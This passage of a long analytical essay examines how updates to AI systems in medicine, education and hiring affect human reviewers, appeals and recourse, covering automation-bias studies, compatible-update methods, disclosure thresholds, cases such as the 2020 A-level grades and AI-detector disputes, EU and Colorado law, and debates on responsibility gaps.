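Mohanty and colleagues also asked participants after each search whether the model had changed since the previous search. Participants were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing, even though the old model returned an average of 378 results per search and the new one returned 20. They said the model had changed 57% of the time when it had and 62% of the time when it had not.

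The participants saw a different photograph each time, so the result shows that people can fail to recognize a large change when the cases also vary, as they do in a clinic or a pile of essays. The participants were members of the public, though, and an experienced radiologist might not do as badly.

Telling people about the new model helped only partly. In a second study, ten regular users of a Civil War photo website could switch between the two models for two weeks. Most preferred the new one, but they had conflicting theories about what it did differently. One thought it had started to read text in the photographs. Another thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time.

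People may also hold on to impressions of a system's accuracy for too long. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 participants worked with AI on three unrelated tasks and carried their belief about its accuracy from one task to the next. The AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task had no significant effect beyond the impression it left. The experiment changed the task, not the AI version, but a reviewer using a newly updated system could make the same mistake.

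### Following wrong advice

A reviewer who doesn't know that a system has changed could still catch its new errors by judging each case independently, but studies suggest that many doctors don't do this. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings on the standard scale for suspicious findings. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

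| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The design resembles an unannounced bad update because a system that had always been right began making errors without warning. But the researchers made up the system's suggestions, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases. The study measured how much wrong advice can sway a radiologist, but not how often this happens in practice.

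Experience sometimes protects doctors from an AI's errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, including some in which the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called those scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* similarly found that misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on malignant breast cases, while the accuracy of trainees who had completed a breast imaging rotation held steady. The groups were small, but both results suggest that the ability to judge a case without the AI, which an update can't take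 away, matters more than familiarity with the product.

Showing physicians an AI's reasoning may not protect them from its biased answers. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians often kept or worsened their answers after a language model gave them a biased response, and reading its reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimated odds ratio is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 7 to almost 7,000.

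*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. If this also applies outside medicine, teachers would be more likely to accept a wrong AI-detection percentage than a wrong essay mark, which they can check by reading the essay, and recruiters would rarely question an AI's ranking of 600 applications.

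Doctors can also trust AI too little. Five radiology societies warn in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that some people who read scans reject AI advice even when it is good. A doctor who has seen an update go wrong might ignore the next version even if it is better.

### Updates that preserve correct results

One remedy is to change the system in ways that leave the reviewer's knowledge intact. Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

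compatibility score = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

An update has a compatibility score of 1 if it causes no negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. If Transpara's top score counts as correct, the compatibility score in the Norwegian data is 0.98 for screen-detected cancers and 0.73 for interval cancers.

Ordinary training takes no account of the old version, so compatibility can be low even when accuracy rises. Bansal and colleagues trained a model on 200 examples to predict deaths in the hospital, then trained its replacement on 5,000. The AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was only 0.40, so the new model was wrong about 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Few real updates involve such a large increase in training data, so this is probably an extreme case.

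Their solution is to train the new model with an extra penalty, on top of the usual one for any error, for errors on cases that the old model got right. The developer decides how large the extra penalty is. In tests on data about hospital deaths, reoffending and loans, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible and reduced accuracy only slightly, while a heavy one reduced it noticeably.

A recruiter's system ranks candidates rather than giving answers that are right or wrong. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles and Denton, 2023) adapted the method to models that rank patients by risk. The updated models ranked patients as accurately as models chosen by existing methods, and their compatibility was 0.019 higher, a small gain.

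Compatibility also depends on what each user has learned. Two radiologists may trust the same system for different kinds of patients, so an update can disrupt only one of them. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tested updates tailored to individual users, with uneven results. In one test, the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy improved by 60.5% for one user and by 3.9% for another.

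The method needs cases with known answers. Hatherley points out that medicine lacks these for some conditions, such as sepsis, which has no agreed diagnostic test. In hiring, the known answers might just be recruiters' past choices, and a compatible update would preserve any prejudices in those choices. A company that builds an essay marker on another company's language model usually can't apply the penalty, because it doesn't train the model.

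Hatherley suggests that simpler models may often be the best choice until better remedies exist. A reviewer could compare two short decision trees line by line and see what an update had changed. He argues that such models often perform as well as opaque ones, and that a slightly less accurate model could still lead to better decisions if people understood it. That seems realistic for a risk score based on a few measurements, but not for reading mammograms, which a short decision tree can't do.

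### Telling reviewers what changed

Developers could also report each change throughout a product's life. Hatherley proposes "update cards" that list new performance figures, changes in the training data and newly discovered weaknesses. He cautions that developers often neglect to revise their documentation, that a system that changes every other day would need too many cards, and that a doctor can't judge from general figures whether to believe the new output for a particular patient.

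Examples may be more useful than figures. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a software agent that collected colored balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each round of corrections, most participants watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. Some watched them on the board they had just corrected, and others on a board where the two versions' scores differed most.

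When the update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the familiar board. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen, so a hospital couldn't judge an update notice by asking doctors whether they liked it.

A developer could apply this to mammography by showing radiologists a few images on which the two versions disagree most. The researchers could calculate which version did better on any board, but a developer would need images with known diagnoses, and a recruitment company would have nothing equivalent to a known diagnosis.

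### Disclosing only changes above a threshold

In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) address which updates users need to know about. Their proposal covers the many updates that fall short of a substantial modification but may still change how people should use the system.

Before release, the developer lists what it will measure, such as accuracy, performance for different groups and stability when the data change. It measures these again after every update and calculates how far the results have moved:

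if distance (measurements at deployment, measurements now) > threshold, tell the users

The simplest distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, whether up or down. The developer has to choose and justify the measurements and the threshold for each product.

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the rule with software that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist center, or wait and reassess. After eight months, a hospital network's new scanner software changes the images. The developer retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its threshold. Overall accuracy improves slightly, and the system stays within its approved limits. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms, and its recommendations for borderline cases switch more often between on-site treatment and transfer.

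They give no figures, but suppose that sensitivity rises from 90% to 91%, false alarms fall from 12% to 11%, and the share of patients over 75 whom the system recommends for transfer rises from 30% to 38%. These changes add up to a total distance of 10 percentage points. If the threshold were 5 points, doctors would see a banner on the triage screen: "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." One tap would show which recommendations had changed, for whom and in which direction. Hospital managers and auditors would get a longer record.

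If the developer had measured only sensitivity and false alarms, the distance would be 2 points and nobody would see the banner. The rule can detect only changes in what the developer measures, so the list of measures should include the negative flip rate as well as averages.

Measuring every update against the original version lets many small changes add up until they trigger a notice. But if a later update returned the stroke system to its original behavior, the distance would fall to zero and doctors would not be notified, even though they had since adapted to the higher transfer rate. Comparing each update with the last version that users were told about would avoid this.

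One objection to update notices is that they overload people. An emergency doctor has minutes to decide, and a hospital may use many AI products, each with its own notices. Staff who see too many will stop reading them. Hatherley himself raises this problem about update cards, and warns that tired users may defer to the system or assume that the newest version is the best.

Ferrario and Hatherley reply that overload is a reason to be selective about notices, not to abandon them. The threshold filters out minor updates, and each group gets only the detail it can use. A doctor sees one sentence about the affected patients when she needs it, and an auditor can read the full validation results.

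This reply is convincing for products that change a few times a year, since a teacher could easily read three notices about an AI detector in that time. It is weaker for a hospital with dozens of products, because a separate threshold for each one doesn't limit the total number of notices. The developer also has a commercial reason to set the threshold high, since a notice may make customers doubt the product. Under the proposal, the developer would have to record any decision not to disclose an update, so that others could review it later.

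The notice's wording also matters. The sample banner doesn't mention that transfers have become more frequent, so a doctor who has no time to tap for details learns only that something has changed and might then reject sound recommendations for elderly patients. Ferrario and Hatherley leave it to future research to test how different notices affect doctors' decisions.

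## Appealing a decision after the system has changed

When a doctor, teacher or recruiter misses an AI system's error, the person it harms can still appeal. But appeals take weeks or months, and the developer may replace the version that made the error before anyone hears the appeal.

### What an appeal needs

An update to a system can undermine each of the conditions an appeal depends on. The affected person has to find out that a system influenced the result before she can appeal. She then needs a reason to argue against, and the data the system used, to look for mistakes. Someone has to be able to identify the version that was used. The reviewer needs the power to overturn the result, and has to answer while it can still make a difference.

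| Condition | How an update can break it |
|---|---|
| Knowing that a system played a part | An update adds automatic ranking to software that an employer bought to store applications |
| A reason | The developer's explanation tool now describes the new version |
| The data | The new version takes different inputs, and nobody saved the old ones |
| The version that decided | The developer has deleted it, or a supplier has switched off the underlying model |
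| A reviewer who can overturn the result | The reviewer reruns the case on the new version and treats its output as the answer |
| An answer in time | The employer fills the job while staff work out which version was running |

Losing the old version matters less when a person can redo the whole decision without it. A Texas family that pays for a rescore gets a human reader, who needs only the essay and the marking guide. A teacher can't redo an AI detector's estimate by reading an essay and working out what percentage of it a chatbot wrote. In hiring, a recruiter can reassess a rejected résumé, but whether it belonged in the top 50 depends on the other 599 applications and how the old version scored them.

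Rerunning the case on the current version may give a different result, but that doesn't show which result is correct. For the interval cancers in the Norwegian mammography data, a rerun on Transpara's new version would have been about as likely to remove a correct warning as to add one. With a language model, even two runs of the same version can give different results.

### Advice that stops being true

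Some people would rather know how to succeed next time than win an appeal. Computer scientists use the term "recourse" for a change a person could make that would turn a rejection into an acceptance. Typical advice is that an applicant will pass if they gain a particular certificate. But this advice is based on one version of the model, which may change before the person has followed it, which could take months.

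Suppose an employer accepts applicants who score at least 70. The first version of its software gives 5 points for each year of experience, half a point for each mark on a skills test, and 20 points for a certificate. An applicant with four years of experience, 64 marks and no certificate scores 52. The employer tells her, correctly, that the certificate would raise her score to 72.

She spends six months earning the certificate. Meanwhile, many other applicants have earned it too, so it no longer distinguishes good workers as well as it did. The developer retrains the model, which now gives only 8 points for the certificate and 0.6 for each test mark.

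| Applicant | First version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| As she first applied | 52 | 58.4 |
| With the certificate | 72 | 66.4 |
| With the certificate and 70 test marks | 75 | 70 |

She did what the employer told her to do and still fails. Nobody lied to her, and the new model may well be better at picking good workers.

Ferrario and Loi (2022) showed in *The Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations Over Time* that retraining a model can invalidate advice about what a person should change to get a different decision. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) tested this problem in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* on German credit records that were later corrected, US small-business loans from different periods, and student records from two Portuguese schools. Standard methods often gave advice that worked for the original model but failed after the data changed.

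Their remedy is to prepare for an update when giving the advice. The method considers all models within a set distance of the current one, finds the one least favorable to the person, and chooses the change that minimizes:

loss under the least favorable nearby model + λ × cost of the change to the person

The loss is high when the change fails to get the person accepted, and λ sets how much her effort counts. In the example, the method might recommend both the certificate and six more test marks, which would be enough under either version. That advice lasts longer but requires extra work, which is unnecessary if the model never changes. It also protects her only against updates of about the size the developer expected, and a switch to a different company's language model could be a much larger change.

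Competition can make the advice fail even without an update. If an employer interviews only the top 50 applicants and 100 people earn the certificate, at least 50 of them won't get an interview. Fonseca and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Setting the Right Expectations* and found that recourse stayed reliable over time only under a narrow set of conditions.

An employer with a fixed pass mark could honor the advice it gave applicants for a year by accepting anyone who meets the old requirement. It would hire a few people whom the new model rates lower, which seems fair because it told them what to do. An employer that ranks applicants for one job can't make that promise, so it should not tell anyone that a certificate will be enough.

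### Disputes over grades, teachers and cheating

Education provides the best evidence about appeals, because students and teachers have publicly fought over automated results for years. The best-known disputes show how an appeal fails. Updates did not cause most of the harm in those cases, but an update would usually have made the problem worse.

#### The A-level grades of 2020

In March 2020 the British government canceled that summer's exams because of COVID-19. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, asked schools to predict each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. It then used a statistical model to set A-level grades, on which most English university offers depend.

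For each grade in a subject, the model calculated what share of a school's students should get it:

share = C + r × (q − p)

C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years. A national model used exams students took when they were younger to predict this share for this year's students (q) and for the earlier ones (p). The last term, r, is the fraction of this year's students whose earlier results were on record.

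Suppose 10% of a school's history students usually got an A*, the top grade. If p is 12%, q is 17% and every student has earlier results, the share who get an A* is 10 + 17 − 12, or 15%. In a class of 20, the first three students in the school's ranking would get an A*, but the fourth could not, however good her work was. Teachers' predicted grades counted fully only in classes of about five or fewer, and did not count at all in classes of more than about 15.

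Students received their grades on August 13. The model had set 39.1% of the grades below the teachers' predictions, 35.6% by one grade and 3.5% by more. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by about 2 points at state comprehensives, partly because independent schools have more small classes.

Students could not appeal on their own behalf. A school could appeal if an exam board had used the wrong data or procedure, or if the school's past results were a misleading guide, but not simply because a student deserved a better grade. Shortly before results day, ministers promised that schools could also appeal using mock exam results. Ofqual published the criteria on August 15 and withdrew them the same evening. Two days later the government gave every student the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's.

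The harm came from the model's design. Ofqual built the model for a single summer and did not update it between results day and the reversal. The model reproduced each school's past results, as intended, so an appeal limited to errors of data or procedure could not help an unusually strong student at a weak school. Individual appeals would also have been far too slow, because about 280,000 grades had been lowered and universities were already filling their places. The reversal was quick because it applied to everyone, but it made the grades harder to compare with those of other years. About 38% were A or A*, compared with about 25% a year earlier.

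#### Houston's secret teacher scores

The Houston Independent School District used EVAAS, software from SAS Institute, to estimate how much each teacher had raised students' test scores. The district used the results to help decide whose contracts to renew. SAS treated the software as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score.

The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge rejected several of its claims in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. The judge let the union go to trial on its claim that the district violated teachers' right to due process by giving them no meaningful way to check their scores, but did not find that any particular score was wrong. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as the scores could not be verified.

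Secrecy caused this harm, but the case also shows why correcting one result can be difficult. The district had told teachers that it could not fix one score on its own. Changing one teacher's data would mean paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which could change every other teacher's score. An applicant in a ranked list faces the same difficulty, because moving her up moves someone else down. An update between the decision and the appeal would make a correction even harder, because rerunning the analysis on the updated system would change the other scores even if the data had no errors.

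The settlement's standard is useful for systems that change. If a school can't reproduce a score, it shouldn't use the score to end someone's career. A developer that deletes old versions would fail that standard even if it had published all its code at the time.

#### The Massachusetts essay error of 2025

Massachusetts uses automated scoring for essays in its state exam, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS). In the summer of 2025, a third-grade teacher in Lowell read her students' essays alongside their preliminary scores and noticed some were scored far too low. The district told the state, and the testing contractor, Cognia, found that the system had scored about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays incorrectly. Cognia rescored the mis-scored essays, and the state notified 145 districts.

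The error affected fewer than two essays in a thousand. People routinely gave about 10% of essays a second reading, and a random sample of that size would have included about 140 of the wrongly marked ones. But a single low mark looks like an ordinary disagreement, and the pattern went unseen until a teacher who knew her students noticed it.

State officials attributed the error to a temporary technical problem, which could mean an update or an ordinary fault. The correction worked because the essays still existed, teachers could see them next to the scores, and the results were preliminary. Cognia also searched for every affected essay instead of waiting for families to complain. Without that search, students whose teachers had not noticed the error would have kept the wrong scores.

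#### AI detectors

A student accused of using a chatbot has far fewer ways to challenge the decision. She can't check the detector's percentage, and a person can't replace it by rereading the essay, the way a human rescorer can replace an essay engine's score. Her best evidence is usually something like her drafts, the document's editing history or a conversation in which she explains her argument.

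The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university disputed the total but confirmed that it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigating. It cleared one nursing student, but only after six months, during which she was applying for her first job with a transcript that listed her results as withheld. The university stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

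A student at Adelphi University in New York sued after Turnitin's detector flagged his history essay. Early in 2026, a state judge found that the university had no valid basis for its decision and ordered it to clear his record, but few students can afford a lawsuit over one essay.

Most of the harm in both cases came from opacity and from universities' willingness to act on a percentage. Updates add a separate problem, because Turnitin doesn't rescore old reports. Suppose a university accused a student in September 2025 and held the hearing in November. Turnitin updated its detector between those dates, so the panel would be judging her by a score from a version that the university no longer used on anyone else.

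If the university resubmits the essay and the percentage falls from 60% to an asterisk, the accusation has lost its main support. If it rises to 80%, that adds little, because the new version might make the same mistakes as the old one. A university could therefore offer a rerun to any accused student and count only a lower result. This would let off some students who cheated, but the university could still use any other evidence it had. Without such a rule, the outcome may depend on whether a student knows about the update.

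The clearest example of an error caused by an update is Turnitin's bug of December 2023, which let the detector score essays that were too short. A student accused over such an essay had strong grounds for appeal, but she could use them only if someone told her about the bug.

### What European law requires

Three European provisions could help a person whose result came from an old version. None explicitly requires anyone to keep that version.

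Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people obtain their personal data. If a decision was fully automated and had legal or similarly serious effects, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. The organization normally has a month to reply and can extend this by two months for complex requests.

On February 27, 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what people must be told about automated decisions in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer could not understand it, but it might be enough to explain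 how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer can see.

The ruling did not concern an update, but the principles "actually applied" in March must be those of the version that ran in March, so an explanation generated from June's version would not satisfy the ruling. A company that can't reconstruct the March version may be unable to comply. The court's suggestion about different data also resembles recourse and has the same weakness. "With €200 more income you would have passed" may correctly explain the refusal but be useless as advice for the next application.

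Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but under the contract and consent exceptions a person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A human reviewer can consider the original evidence without the old version of the system, so this right remains more useful after an update than a right to an explanation.

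The word "solely" limits both rights. In the A-level dispute, Ofqual maintained that its model made no automated decisions because teachers and exam board staff took part. A university can similarly argue that a panel, not the detector, found a student guilty. But in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, ranking job applicants may be an automated decision if the recruiter never looks below the top 50.

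Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, including many in hiring and education, even if a person makes the final decision. Someone seriously affected can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article sets no deadline and gives no right to a new decision. It will probably matter little before December 2027, when the Act's duties for hiring and education systems begin.

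The Act requires developers to keep technical documentation, which identifies the version, for ten years, but deployers have to keep the system's logs for only six months unless another law requires longer. A student who complains in the following school year might therefore be able to find out how the old version worked, but not what it did with her essay.

### Colorado's law from January 2027

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, deals with versions and updates more directly. Legislators introduced it on May 1, 2026, and Governor Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It replaced the state's earlier AI act and applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, in fields including education and employment. The law covers systems whose output "materially influences" a decision, for example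 by scoring or ranking people.

| Duty | What it offers someone whose version has gone |
|---|---|
| Explain an adverse decision within 30 days | A plain description of the decision and the system's role |
| Provide details on request | The system's name, developer and version number, if it has one |
| Allow corrections | Correction of wrong facts, but not of scores, predictions or opinions |
| Offer human review where commercially reasonable | A trained reviewer who looks at the original evidence and can overturn the decision |
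| Keep records for three years | Evidence of which version was in use |
| Give notice of material updates | Nothing directly, because the notice goes from developer to deployer |

Colorado's requirement to provide a version number improves on New York City's law, which doesn't require one. But a Colorado deployer has to provide the number only if the developer has supplied it, and some products, such as the AI scribes that Fox and colleagues audited, have none.

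Under the law, developers' records must include version identifiers and changelogs, while deployers' records "may include" them. Neither developers nor deployers have to keep a working copy of the old model. An applicant could learn in 2028 that version 4.2 rejected her and that version 4.3 changed how the product treats career breaks, and still find that nobody can run version 4.2.

#### Which updates count

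A material update is one that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to affect outputs or performance in a way relevant to the system's intended use. The definition includes new parameters and default settings, so it would cover a retrained model or a new threshold. It excludes bug fixes and maintenance that have no such effect. The developer is the first to judge whether an update is material, and must notify deployers of one that is "within a reasonable time", which could be after the update. It can give notice through public release notes if it also tells each deployer about them.

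The notice could reach no one when a supplier replaces a general-purpose model. The disclosure duties apply to a developer only if someone marketed, configured or licensed the system for this kind of decision, so a company that sells a general chatbot model may not have to notify the developer of a résumé tool built on it. The tool's developer would then have to detect the change itself.

#### The rules on explanations and reviews

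The law leaves many details to the state attorney general. The August 11 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required deployers to give specific reasons, such as "credit score and length of employment," rather than "internal standards or policies." If a score was a main reason, the deployer would have had to disclose it.

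Business groups objected, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) responded to a revised draft of October 6, which still treated final scores and ranks as personal data that people could request. Crenshaw argued that competitors or fraudsters could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. This is plausible if someone collects thousands of scores, but one applicant's score reveals very little, and each update makes such knowledge less useful. Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules. The privacy organization EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay together asked for stronger rules.

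The August draft would have required the deployer to repeat the decision-making process after correcting an error in the data, but it did not specify which version of the software to use if there had been an update. Suppose the applicant in the earlier example had the certificate from the start but the software failed to read it. The correction would raise her score from 52 to 72 under the version that rejected her, and she would pass. Under the retrained version she would get 66.4 and fail again, even though the employer had admitted its mistake and followed the rule.

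Human review avoids this problem if the reviewer looks at the application itself. The draft barred AI from assisting the review and called for a reviewer who had not made the original decision, whenever feasible. But one of its examples weakens that protection. After a store's software rejects a customer for a credit card, the reviewer can end the review by confirming that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was too low. An applicant who lost her place because an update changed the weights would get the same answer, since the new version also works as its developer intended.

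The deployer also doesn't have to offer a review unless it is commercially reasonable. The August draft listed factors for judging this, such as the harm, whether it can be reversed, the deployer's size and the cost. It presumed that a review is reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. The presumption would probably not cover an applicant rejected for one of many jobs.

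Timing is also a weakness, because the draft gave deployers 45 days to finish a review. An applicant who learns of a rejection on day 30 and requests a review that day might wait until day 75, by which time the employer may have hired someone and the developer may have updated the software. The draft would have put the rejection on hold during the review "where possible", but an employer that rejected 77 applicants, as in another of the draft's examples, is unlikely to keep the job open for all of them.

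#### The position in December 2026

The attorney general adopted the rules on November 19, but they were not yet final in early December, according to the recruitment newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). The adopted text keeps the 10-day limit for confirming a request for review and the 45-day limit for completing the review. It also gives deployers 15 days to answer a request for more information.

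Colorado's rules also address the loophole that weakened New York City's law, which lets employers claim that a ranking was only one factor among several. If a decision-maker saw a score or rank before or during the decision, the rules presume that it affected the outcome. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker had the time, authority and expertise to review other substantial information independently. Crenshaw criticized the October version of this presumption for confusing correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter may simply agree with the software. The objection is fair, but an applicant has no way to prove what a recruiter was thinking, and a careful recruiter can keep notes to use as evidence.

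Enforcement may be the law's weakest part. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and individuals can't sue under it. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins, if a fix is possible. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first budget year, based on an estimated need for 0.4 of a full-time employee.

A federal court order has also paused enforcement during a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Staney reported on December 3 that the pause was still in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) quotes the order, which covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. If that ruling comes in March 2027, the state apparently could not act on an employer's failure to send an explanation in January.

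#### Schools and other exemptions

Public schools and most universities are subject to FERPA, the federal law on student records. They can meet Colorado's requirements through their existing records and appeals procedures if these offer a reasonable way to correct data and seek reconsideration. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but FERPA's procedures cover inaccurate records, not disputes about whether a mark was deserved. Expelling a student because of an AI detector's result would seem to count as a covered decision, since it ends access to education. A single essay mark probably would not, unless it affected admission or a scholarship.

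California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), businesses must let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it, with exceptions that include some hiring and admissions tools. People can also ask for the specific output and an explanation of how the system produced it. But the rules apply only to larger businesses whose systems substantially replace human judgment. They don't cover software that ranks applicants if a recruiter understands the ranking, considers other information and can change the result, though Colorado's law could still apply.

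### What a patient can contest

Colorado's law offers patients very little because it largely exempts health care providers and insurers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, as well as medical devices that the FDA oversees. Providers need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, though they have more detailed duties when software helps decide who gets financial assistance. People applying for jobs at a hospital keep their rights under the law, so a nurse rejected by a ranking program could ask for its version number, but a patient whose mammogram was scored by a program could not.

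The exemption relies on other rules to protect patients. The FDA reviews diagnostic software before sale, but that review doesn't give an individual patient an explanation or a second decision. European law has a similar gap. Article 86 of the AI Act covers only systems on the Act's list of uses, which leaves out most diagnostic software because it is classed as high-risk for being a medical device. The GDPR's rights are also hard to apply when a radiologist reads every image, because a court could reasonably find that the radiologist, not the software, made the decision.

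A patient can contest a false alarm fairly easily, because more tests usually settle it within weeks. If the system misses a cancer, she gets an all-clear, has no reason to doubt it, and may learn of the cancer only when symptoms appear a year or two later. Developers could have released several new versions of the system by then. An appeal deadline of 30 or 45 days after the decision would pass before she knew there was a problem.

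She can still get an account of what happened. England's breast screening program reviews the earlier mammograms of women who develop interval cancers and offers to tell them the result. Radiologists can do this without the old software, because they have the images. They need to guard against hindsight, since a faint mark is easier to see once they know where the tumor was.

Rerunning the image on newer software adds a second kind of hindsight. In the Norwegian data, the 23 interval cancers that moved up to the top score did so only with a version that did not exist when the women were screened. A high score from that version does not show that the clinic was careless, though it could matter in a claim for damages. The score the radiologist had at the time is more useful, if it is stored with the version number and the threshold. A reviewer can then tell a woman whether the software flagged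 the place where her cancer later appeared and whether one or two radiologists read the image.

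## Who is answerable for harm from an updated system

An appeal can clear a student's record, but it doesn't decide who should make up for the months she spent applying for jobs with her results withheld. That depends on who is accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another, the other can question and judge that conduct, and the first may then face consequences. For someone an AI system has harmed, the most useful consequence is usually redress, such as compensation or a reopened application.

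Accountability differs from blame, which requires that someone did wrong. A hospital can owe a patient an explanation and compensation for an error that none of its staff could have avoided. Accountability also differs from legal liability, which covers only what a court will enforce. Colorado's new law will require employers to explain rejections, but an applicant who gets no explanation can't sue under it.

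### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they knew enough to foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone meets this condition. The manufacturer knows how the machine works, and the operator controls how to use it.
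3. A machine that learns in use follows rules that nobody wrote, and those rules can change after it leaves the manufacturer.
4. For some of what the machine does, therefore, neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough knowledge or control to be responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the gap.

The third step describes few of the systems that hospitals, schools and employers use today. Most change only when someone decides to retrain the model, release a new version or move the threshold. The usual reply to Matthias is that whoever makes that decision stays responsible for its results. A person who lets an untrained dog loose in a park can't predict whom it will bite, but can predict that it might bite someone. Similarly, a developer can't name the patients whose results an update will make worse, but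 can estimate how many by running both versions on old cases.

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson argues that people decide who answers for a machine through laws, contracts and professional rules. Because they can decide differently, she does not consider a gap in responsibility to be a property of the technology.

The reply is less convincing when everyone has been careful. Suppose a developer tests an update properly, the hospital adjusts its threshold, and the new version finds many more cancers but misses a few that the old one flagged. Blaming anyone for those misses would be unfair, so Matthias seems right that such harms can leave nobody to blame. But the hospital can still explain what happened, and it or the developer can still pay compensation. A defender of Matthias might call that insurance rather than responsibility, though the difference may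 not matter much to a patient deciding whether to trust the screening program.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a general-purpose model changes without notice, because the deployer didn't choose the update and may not know about it. The deployer did choose a product that could change this way, but how responsible that makes it depends on whether it could have bought something more stable, and a small school may not have had that option.

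### Many hands and the nearest person

In most cases, it is hard to say who is answerable because so many people are involved. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When a résumé ranker rejects a good applicant, one company has trained the language model, another has written the instructions, a manager has set the cut-off and a recruiter has read only the top of the list. Each can truthfully say that their part alone would have done no harm.

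Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner (1993) found in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that one of its software errors had also existed in the previous model. The error had hurt nobody there because hardware locks cut off the beam. The manufacturer left those locks out of the new machine and relied on the software. Neither the old code nor the decision to remove the locks would have caused an overdose alone.

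When an automated system causes harm, the blame often falls on whoever was operating it at the time. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation. Elish studied the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the equipment that had misled them or suddenly handed them control.

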